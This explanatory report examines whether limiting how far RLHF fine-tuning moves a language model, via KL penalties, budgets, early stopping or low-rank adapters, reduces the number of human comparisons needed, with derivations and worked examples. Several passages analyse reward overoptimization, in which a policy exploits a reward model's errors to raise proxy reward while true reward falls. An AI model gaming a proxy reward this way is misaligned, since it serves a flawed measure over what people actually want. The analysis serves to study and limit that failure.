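# Does limiting how far fine-tuning moves a model reduce the human feedback needed?

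## What is being limited, and what is human feedback used for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. During this last step, developers usually limit how far the language model can move from its starting version. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 did this with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

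Developers introduced the limit to keep the model's text sensible. Theorists later argued that it also reduces the number of human comparisons needed, which would matter because comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Whether it does depends a good deal on whether the model is supposed to learn the behavior people wanted or the compromise that the limit sets between that behavior and staying close to the original model.

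### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy, written π. Training starts from a reference policy, π0, which is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example responses.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts in three steps. They first sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the original human-written ones, and asked labelers to pick the better of two. Next they used those choices to train a reward model, a function that takes a post and a summary and returns a number. Finally they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Their public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

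Researchers use human judgments to fit the reward model, then train the policy on its own samples, which can be far more numerous. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model and 2 million sampled responses for the policy. (Each label marked the best of four responses, whereas a comparison elsewhere usually means a choice between two.) Training can therefore use less human feedback only if the reward model can be less accurate, or needs to be accurate on fewer kinds of response.

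Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The formula allows for disagreement between people. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their project agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

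Fitting the reward model means finding the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. This is harmless for the policy, which only has to choose among responses to the same prompt.

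The reward model's output is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is what people want. The two may differ greatly on responses unlike any that the labelers saw, and a policy trained hard enough on the proxy can drift towards those responses. Overoptimization is when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

### Measuring movement

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, taken over the new policy's responses:

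KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)], summed over all responses y

Take a prompt that asks why the sky is blue, and suppose that only three responses are possible. The reference policy gives a vague answer with probability 0.6, a correct but rambling one with probability 0.3, and a clear and correct one with probability 0.1. After some training the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then

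KL = 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.220 + 0 + 0.805 = 0.585

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Almost all of the divergence comes from the clear answer, which the new policy gives five times as often as before. KL divergence is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes the result, in this example to 0.498. In the direction used for the penalty, it is most sensitive to a new policy that often gives responses the reference policy rarely gave. If the new policy gives any response that the reference policy never gives, the divergence is infinite.

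Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy being trained and average their log-ratios. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), so small changes can add up to a large total in a long response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual implementation, which gives the reward once, at the end of the response, and spreads the penalty across the tokens.

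### The penalized goal

With a penalty, training aims to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π0)

averaged over prompts. The number β is the penalty strength, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. When the reward in this expression is the true reward, it is the penalized goal; in practice developers have to put the proxy reward in its place.

The problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

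π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. The derivation, which Lambert works through, is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π0) − r/β. Since π0 · exp(r/β) equals Z · π*, that average is the same as KL(π‖π*) − log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is zero only when π equals π*. Multiplying back by −β gives a useful identity:

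value of π on the penalized goal = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

So a policy falls short of the best achievable value by exactly β times its KL divergence from the best policy.

In this example, the three answers about the sky have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the solution for a large and a small β, next to a policy that always gives the clear answer.

| | Reward | Reference policy | Best for β = 2 | Best for β = 0.5 | Always clear |
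|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Correct but rambling | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Clear and correct | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

With β = 2 the multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, and the policy hardly changes. The vague answer remains the most likely, even if the learner knows the reward perfectly and solves the penalized goal exactly. With β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the clear answer becomes the most likely. Neither policy earns the highest possible true reward, which would require always giving the clear answer. With β = 0.5, always giving it scores 2 − 0.5 × 2.30 = 0.85 on the penalized goal, below the reweighted policy's 1.06.

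The strength of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the solution unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 under the starting model and used β = 0.1 for one summarization task and 0.03 for another. At β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for each standard deviation of reward. That is a weaker restraint than any in the table, though reinforcement learning may stop well short of the exact solution.

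Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and exp(reward/β) serves as the evidence. They observe that maximizing reward without the KL term collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. Solving the formula for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the fine-tuned policy to the reference policy, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to the three-step procedure, uses this result to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, so it still needs the comparisons but not a separate reward model.

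The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Many theoretical papers use η = 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty, as in the recent *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) keeps the letter β but multiplies the KL term by 1/β, which reverses its meaning. This report always uses β for the coefficient that multiplies the KL term, whatever notation the cited paper uses.

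### Budgets, early stopping and best-of-n

A penalty lowers the policy's score more the further it moves, whereas a KL budget allows any policy whose KL divergence is at or below a cap, K. For a known reward the two are interchangeable, because each cap low enough to constrain the policy corresponds to some β. In the sky example, a budget of 1.06 nats leads to the same policy as β = 0.5. However, the correspondence changes with the reward, and training adds noise. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence, such as 6 nats for descriptive writing or 10 for positive sentiment. Their software raised β by up to 2% at a time when the policy was over the target and lowered it when the policy was under.

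Developers can also limit how far a model moves by stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so stopping earlier leaves the model closer to where it started. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the stand-in for true reward as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

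Best-of-n sampling involves no training of the policy at all. The reference policy produces n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. This amounts to a new policy, and its conventional KL divergence from the reference policy is

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 that is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. The value grows slowly after that, reaching about 10 nats at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used.

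*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound and that the true KL divergence can be far below it. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely responses, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. In the sky example, best-of-16 has a true divergence of 1.62 nats rather than the formula's 1.84, and best-of-1,000 cannot exceed 2.30. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the n samples almost never contain a repeat. This is often a reasonable assumption for long text, but it can fail badly for short answers.

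The same KL divergence can correspond to different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two.

### Counting comparisons

Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Here the samples are comparisons, and the threshold, ε, is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best achievable value of the goal.

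Two growth rates recur. At the slow rate, the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many, just as a pollster must interview four times as many people to halve the margin of error. At the fast rate, the number grows like 1/ε, so halving the error takes only twice as many. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of comparisons by 100 at the slow rate and by 10 at the fast one. Both rates leave out a constant factor, which may depend on β, so a fast rate does not guarantee fewer comparisons at any particular ε.

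A sample complexity also means little without a stated goal, because a theorem about getting close to the best penalized value may not apply to getting close to the highest expected reward. In the sky example with β = 2, a policy within 0.01 of the best penalized value still has an expected reward well under 1, out of a possible 2. To come within 0.01 of the highest expected reward, a policy has to give the clear answer at least 99 times in 100.

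### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward minus a penalty for deviating from some prior behavior. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. Their rewards were hand-written rules, such as those of music theory. They did not trust these rules to capture everything that makes a melody good, and the penalty preserved what the network had learned from data.

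*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied KL control to chatbots. The system had to learn from a fixed batch of past conversations without trying out new replies, and standard algorithms in that setting overestimate the value of replies that the batch barely covers. The KL penalty steered the chatbot towards realistic replies and kept them varied. The work was motivated partly by the scarcity of human data, but it aimed to get a usable policy from the data available and did not estimate how many fewer labels a penalized learner needs.

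Later the same year, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to language models trained on human comparisons. They used it to keep the policy's output varied, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic, which labelers were not asked to judge. Their samples from a model trained without the penalty are strings of loosely cheerful words, with phrases such as "easily easily easily!" repeated across unrelated stories. When a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place, the model produced fluent text of the kind labelers had been told to rate lowest, which showed how much of the coherence came from the penalty.

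Recent practice fits these original purposes. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists 2026 training recipes for software agents that drop the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He links the penalty's smaller role to rewards from automatic checks, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model.

The claim that the penalty saves labels dates only from 2024, when *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* made what it called "a first attempt" to show the penalty's statistical benefits. Its central result is a fast rate for the penalized objective.

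## Why would a model that stays close need fewer comparisons?

There are two arguments for why limiting movement might reduce the number of comparisons needed. One concerns distribution shift, the difference between the responses people compared and the responses the trained policy produces. The other concerns capacity. A model that cannot move far from its starting point can represent fewer functions, so fewer examples are enough to choose among them. The arguments rely on different measures of distance and often apply to different models, and one can hold where the other fails.

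### Errors matter only where the policy goes

If people compare responses sampled from the reference policy π0, the reward model's errors on other kinds of response do no harm unless the fine-tuned policy produces such responses. A policy that stays close to π0 rarely does, so a less accurate reward model, fitted to fewer comparisons, may be enough.

Let e be the reward model's error on a response, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. We want to bound the average of e under the new policy π minus its average under π0. We call this difference the exaggeration because it is the amount by which the reward model overestimates how much better π is than π0.

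The first step follows from the identity for the penalized goal, by which no policy's value exceeds β · log Z. With β set to 1 and an arbitrary function f in place of the reward, this becomes the entropy inequality:

average of f under π ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log(average of exp(f) under π0)

Now let f be t · (e − m), where m is the average error under π0 and t is any positive number. The left side is then t times the exaggeration. If the policy's KL divergence is at most K, dividing by t gives

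exaggeration ≤ K/t + (1/t) · log(average of exp(t · (e − m)) under π0)

The next step needs an assumption, which is that the errors under π0 have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average on the right is then at most exp(t²s²/2), so

exaggeration ≤ K/t + t · s²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where its two terms are equal, and there it comes to

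exaggeration ≤ s · √(2K)

A policy that has not moved has K = 0 and cannot exploit the reward model's errors, however large they are. At K = 2 nats the exaggeration is at most 2s, and at K = 8 it is at most 4s. By the conventional formula for best-of-n sampling, picking the best of about 19 responses gives K = 2, and picking the best of about 8,100 gives K = 8.

The bound describes a worst case, in which all of the policy's KL divergence from π0 goes toward favoring overrated responses. If the errors are exactly normal, reweighting π0 by exp(t · e) produces this worst case. When a policy is trained on a reasonable proxy, much of its movement is toward responses that really are better. If the true reward and the errors are normal and independent, and the errors have half the standard deviation of the true reward, the proxy exaggerates the reward of its best policy by about 45% of the maximum.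 The bound doesn't apply if the errors are heavy-tailed.

The square root appeared in statistics before anyone used it for language models. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) studied analysts who look at their data before deciding which result to report, such as one who measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation. That correlation will tend to shrink when someone repeats the study, because noise partly determined which gene the analyst picked. Russo and Zou proved that the average bias is at most σ√(2I), where σ measures the noise in each estimate and I is the mutual information between the noise and the choice of result. With 2,000 genes to choose from, I is at most log 2,000 = 7.6 nats, so the average bias is at most 3.9σ. If the analyst instead reports one of the top 100 genes at random,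 I is at most log 20 = 3.0 nats, and the limit falls to 2.4σ. Training a policy on a reward model poses the same problem, with responses in place of genes and KL divergence in place of mutual information.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the inequality to the reward itself instead of its error. If the reward under π0 has standard deviation σ and Gaussian-like tails, no policy within K nats can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K), however it is trained. The factor that limits the damage from errors therefore also limits the improvement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that this cap is exact when the reward is normal with the same variance under the starting policy and the best one.

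### From error to comparisons

The bound does not mention the number of comparisons, n. To bring it in, one has to say how fast the reward model's error s falls as n grows, and what follows is an illustration, not a theorem. Suppose the reward model has d effective parameters, for instance a weight on each of d features of a response. Fitting d weights to n independent observations typically leaves an average squared error proportional to d/n, so take s² ≈ d/n. Requiring the exaggeration to stay below ε then gives

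n ≈ 2dK/ε²

With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, a budget of 2 nats requires 40,000 comparisons, a quarter of the 160,000 required with a budget of 8 nats. In this argument, staying close reduces the number of comparisons by a constant factor, but the number still grows like 1/ε², the slow rate.

These numbers are optimistic for two reasons. First, a choice between two responses carries less information than a direct measurement of their rewards. For a linear reward model and pairs sampled independently from π0, the constant in front of d/n is at least 2 under the Bradley–Terry formula, which at least doubles the counts. Second, the target only requires that the reward model not overstate the policy's improvement by more than 0.1. A guarantee that the policy comes within 0.1 of the best policy in the budget must also account for the reward model, which may underrate that best policy by up to s√(2K).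 This doubles the total error, so keeping it within 0.1 takes four times as many comparisons, or 160,000 and 640,000 before the first correction.

The linear dependence on K assumes that d is fixed. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyze a setting in which every response has its own independent reward, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. In this setting, n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which only a fraction p suit any given prompt. They prove that the policy then cannot gain more than σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pn)), however far it moves. Making full use of a budget of K nats therefore requires 1 + 2pn to be at least e^K. Under this requirement, going from 2 nats to 8 multiplies the comparisons needed by about 470, whereas the earlier formula multiplies them by 4. Real reward models generalize from one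 response to similar ones, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between, though in their experiments returns to extra comparisons diminished about as quickly as their theory predicts.

Either way, a tighter budget needs fewer comparisons for the same ε, but it is less clear that ε should stay the same. With σ = 1, a policy can gain at most 2 at 2 nats and at most 4 at 8 nats. A developer who tolerates an error of one-tenth of the possible gain can accept ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4 respectively. With d = 100, the formula then gives 10,000 comparisons for both. K cancels because error and possible gain both grow with the square root of K. By the distribution-shift argument, then, a tighter budget saves comparisons if the permitted error is a fixed amount of reward, but not if it is a fixed share of the possible gain.

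### Confinement as a limit on capacity

The capacity argument starts from a different worry, that a flexible model can fit its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. A PAC-Bayes bound is one way to quantify the risk. Before seeing the examples, the analyst fixes a probability distribution P over the model's parameters, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution, Q. For error rates between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

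error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The KL divergence here compares distributions over parameters, whereas the penalty in RLHF compares distributions over responses. The prior must not depend on the n examples, but it may depend on earlier data, and *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) points out that using earlier data this way tightens the bound. A pretrained model's parameters are a natural choice for the prior, since developers usually set them before collecting the comparisons.

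Suppose P is a normal distribution centered on the starting parameters, and Q has the same spread but is centered on the trained ones. KL(Q‖P) is then proportional to the squared distance between the two centers. If this divergence is 100 nats, about 5,400 comparisons bring the square-root term down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the model moves twice as far, the divergence rises to 400 nats and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 20,400.

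The examples in such a bound can be human comparisons. *VRM* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for a reward model that first infers hidden variables behind people's preferences. It caps how often that model will pick the wrong response in a new pair. The bound applies to the model that learns from the comparisons, which in the three-step procedure is the reward model. A KL penalty on the policy does not make the reward model less flexible. To reduce the number of comparisons needed this way, developers would have to keep the reward model close to its own starting point, or use a method such as DPO, in which the policy itself fits the comparisons.

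Ordinary training may already keep a model fairly close to its starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, asked why stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, produces networks whose performance on new data does not get worse as the networks get larger. They found that training tends to keep the parameters close to their initial values even when nothing in the objective requires it, and that this limits the network's effective capacity. They left open whether the short distance is enough to explain the good performance. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) still listed as an open question whether anyone could prove a capacity bound for networks that stay within a limited distance of their initial parameters, without the bound growing with network width. This work concerns networks that start from random parameters, so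 it applies to fine-tuning only by analogy.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied pretrained models directly. They wanted to know why developers can fine-tune hundreds of millions of parameters on a few thousand examples without severe overfitting. Their method freezes the pretrained parameters θ0 and trains only a short list of d numbers, v, which a fixed random projection P spreads across the whole model:

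θ = θ0 + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the score it gets with full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, it was about 200 on a paraphrase task with roughly 3,700 training examples and about 800 on a question-matching task with 363,000. The 90% threshold is lenient for yes-or-no tasks like these, where guessing would get about half right. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the restricted model needs only 76.5%.

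Intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it was lower in larger models. A good starting model seems to need only a small adjustment for many tasks, which would explain why fine-tuning needs few labels even when nobody limits how far the model moves. Aghajanyan and colleagues also give a bound in which the gap between training error and error on new data grows like √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions trained and n is the number of training examples. For the paraphrase task, √(d/n) is about 0.24 with d = 207, but far above 1 if d is the full parameter count. But the bound covers only models trained inside the small subspace, and they did not prove that ordinary fine-tuning stays in one.

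### Low-rank adapters

Many developers restrict training in a similar way by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which became popular because it saves memory. LoRA freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each chosen matrix the product of two thin ones. Training changes only the thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can take.

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested whether low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can also replace the KL penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rank-8 adapters, changing about 0.2% of the parameters, and had other language models judge its responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The policy won 46.7% of the time when trained with a standard KL penalty and 48.2% when trained without one.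 Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself restricts the model enough to make the penalty unnecessary.

They could not check this because they lacked the hardware to fine-tune the full model without a penalty. The experiment also has little bearing on how many labels are needed, because the adapters were in the policy, while the reward model came from another project that had trained it on a fixed set of human judgments. The adapters also had 16.7 million parameters, even though that was only 0.2% of the total.

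Far smaller adapters can work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes), using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. Their explanation is that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per sampled answer, nearly all of it relevant, whereas a worked solution contains many irrelevant details that training pushes the model to store.

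A human comparison also provides at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons in the summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues contain at most about 8 kilobytes of information about what people prefer. That is more than enough for a 26-byte adapter, but it cannot determine most of the parameters in an adapter with millions of them. Morris and colleagues caution that their models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so a tiny update could be enough to bring out an ability that was already there.

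PAC-Bayes bounds can use the small size of an update to guarantee a model's accuracy on new problems. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) measure the update by the number of bits needed to store it, rather than by the distance between parameters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a large adapter, trained a second copy with a tiny adapter to imitate it, and then rounded the tiny adapter's numbers to a few possible values. For math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, they could guarantee an accuracy on new problems within 6–11% of what they measured, whereas the bound guaranteed nothing for an ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter.

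Zhu and colleagues had between 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts in each area, with automatic checks of the answers. Human comparisons are much scarcer. Leaving out small terms, an update of 5,000 bits fitted to 64,832 comparisons gives √(5,000 × 0.693 / 129,664) = 0.16, so the error on new comparisons could be up to 16 percentage points above the training error. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has at least 3 million parameters. Even at 2.3 bits per parameter, the same calculation gives about 6, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Models with adapters of that size often generalize well, so the guarantee is probably far too pessimistic. The capacity argument is plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, but these bounds do not yet give a useful estimate of how many comparisons staying close saves.

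### Distance between outputs and distance between parameters

The s√(2K) bound depends on how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, while the capacity bounds depend on how far or how freely the parameters have moved. Either distance can be small when the other is large. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes many parameters but no outputs, so the KL divergence is zero. Conversely, the 13 numbers in the experiment by Morris and colleagues were enough to turn many wrong answers into right ones. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so a parameter change that contributes only 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, where the exaggeration can reach 4.5s.

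Low rank restricts the directions in which parameters can move, but not how far they move. LoRA has a separate scaling factor that multiplies the adapter's effect, and Sun and colleagues found that the win rate was about 6 points lower with a factor of 1 than with 64 at the same rank. A developer who relies on an adapter to keep the policy near π0 would therefore still have to measure the KL divergence.

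The two kinds of closeness also protect against different failures. PAC-Bayes bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A well-confined reward model may accurately predict further comparisons between π0's responses and still score the policy's responses inaccurately once the policy has moved 8 nats from π0. A KL penalty limits the damage from that shift but doesn't make the reward model more accurate on π0's responses. In the illustrative formula n ≈ 2dK/ε², the capacity argument concerns d and the distribution-shift argument concerns K. Halving either halves the number of comparisons needed, but a penalty on the policy changes only K.

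Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include both kinds of distance in a single bound. One term multiplies the reward model's error on its training distribution by a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy's responses move away from that distribution. Another term contains the PAC-Bayes divergence between distributions over the policy's parameters, which, in a simplified model of training, grows with the squared distance from the center of the prior. Evaluating the policy on more prompts shrinks this second term, but collecting more comparisons does not affect it. So in this analysis, keeping the policy's parameters close to the center of the prior reduces the number of prompts needed, and prompts are easy to obtain. Keeping its responses close to the reward model's training distribution reduces the accuracy the reward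 model needs. More comparisons can make the reward model more accurate, but Tang and colleagues do not calculate how many are needed for a given amount of movement.

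## How much faster can the penalized goal be learned?

In the distribution-shift argument, a tighter limit on movement reduces the number of comparisons by a constant factor, but that number still grows like 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. If the learner only has to come close to the best value of the penalized goal, which is expected true reward minus β times KL divergence, the number of labels grows like 1/ε as long as ε is smaller than β. When ε is as large as β, the number grows like 1/ε² again.

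### Why earlier analyses found no saving

Theorists studied the penalized goal for some time before anyone showed that it takes fewer human labels to learn. Their usual argument compares two policies. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the reward model's estimate of it. Let π\* be the best penalized policy for r, and π̂ the best penalized policy for r̂, which is what training would produce if it solved the problem exactly. By definition, π̂ scores at least as well as π\* when r̂ supplies the reward. Combining this fact with the definition of the penalized goal gives

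shortfall of π̂ ≤ (average of r − r̂ under π\*) + (average of r̂ − r under π̂)

The KL terms have dropped out. If n labels leave a typical error of about 1/√n, each average is at most about 1/√n times a factor for coverage (how well the labeled responses represent those the two policies give), so bringing the shortfall below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. Zhao, Ye and colleagues observe in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that this argument leaves out the penalty's contribution. It would give the same slow rate if β were zero.

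The argument is correct, but its bound is loose because it treats the two averages separately. In the earlier example, three answers about the sky have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If β = 0.5 and the reward model underrates the clear answer by 0.2 but scores the other two correctly, the learned policy gives the clear answer 57% of the time, while the best penalized policy gives it 66% of the time. The first average is then 0.132 and the second is −0.113. Their absolute values add up to 0.245, which is the kind of bound the old argument relies on, but their sum is only 0.019 because the two policies are similar and the errors nearly cancel. The exact shortfall is even smaller, 0.0096.

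If the reward model's error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exact shortfall falls to 0.0023, about a quarter of what it was. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels, so the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, which is the fast rate.

### Why the loss is quadratic

The identity for the penalized goal gives the exact shortfall:

shortfall of π̂ = β · KL(π̂‖π\*)

The two policies multiply the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r̂/β) and exp(r/β), so their log-ratio on any response is the reward model's error divided by β, minus a constant. When log-ratios are small, KL divergence is about half their variance. Multiplying by β gives

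shortfall ≈ (variance of the reward model's error across responses) / (2β)

In the sky example, the formula gives 0.0090, close to the exact 0.0096. The formula contains a variance, so an error that is the same for every response to a prompt adds nothing to the result. This suits human comparisons, which cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

The penalized goal changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities and has zero slope at its maximum, so a small step away from the maximum lowers its value by an amount proportional to the square of the step. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the single best response, so a tiny error in the reward model can make the learner switch entirely to a different response.

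Whether an error is small depends on β. An error of 0.2 shifts the log-ratio by 0.4 if β is 0.5 and by 20 if β is 0.01. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that if the reward model's errors on the possible responses differ from each other by no more than β, the shortfall is at most three-quarters of their variance divided by β. For larger errors, the approximation can fail, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to the error, as it does without a penalty.

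Korbak and colleagues interpret the best penalized policy as a Bayesian posterior. Under this interpretation, the identity means that maximizing the penalized goal is the same as minimizing the KL divergence between the policy and the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. Liu likewise treats coming within ε of the best penalized value as learning the posterior to within ε/β nats. With ε = 0.01, the tolerance is 0.01 nats if β = 1 and 1 nat if β = 0.01. The looser tolerance at β = 0.01 does not make the problem easier, because a small change in the reward then changes the posterior drastically.

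This posterior is a distribution over responses and does not represent uncertainty about what people want. Collecting more comparisons makes the learner's estimate of the posterior more accurate but does not narrow the posterior itself. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and choosing β is part of choosing the target. The sample-complexity theorems give the number of labels needed after someone has chosen the target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing training settings, which include β.

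### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Let g be the difference between their true rewards, and suppose the learner's estimate of g is off by e. The best penalized policy gives the better response with probability σ(g/β), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner's policy uses g + e in place of g, and its shortfall is at most

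e²/(8β)

The shortfall comes close to this limit when the two responses are about equally good and e is small compared with β.

Without a penalty, the learner always gives the response it estimates to be better. It loses nothing unless the error reverses the order of the two responses, in which case it loses g, which can be almost as large as e. Say the true gap is 0.09 and the learner estimates −0.01, an error of 0.1. The unpenalized learner picks the worse response every time and loses 0.09. With β = 1, the best penalized policy gives the better response 52.2% of the time, and the learner's policy gives it 49.8% of the time. On the penalized goal, the learner's policy falls only 0.00125 short of the best.

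Now suppose that n observations leave an error of 1/√n, as they typically would if each one measured the gap directly with noise of standard deviation 1. To keep the loss below ε = 0.01 without a penalty, the learner needs 1/√n to be at most 0.01, which takes 10,000 observations. With β = 1 it needs 1/(8n) to be at most 0.01, which takes 13. The advantage shrinks as β falls:

| Penalty strength β | Observations sufficient for a shortfall of 0.01 | Saving compared with no penalty |
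|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | about 800-fold |
| 0.1 | 125 | 80-fold |
| 0.01 | 1,250 | 8-fold |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | none |
| No penalty | 10,000 | |

For β = 0.001, the quadratic formula gives 12,500 observations, but 10,000 are enough because the shortfall never exceeds e, with or without a penalty. In this example the saving disappears at β = ε/8. The general theorems leave out constants such as the 8, so they put this point at β ≈ ε.

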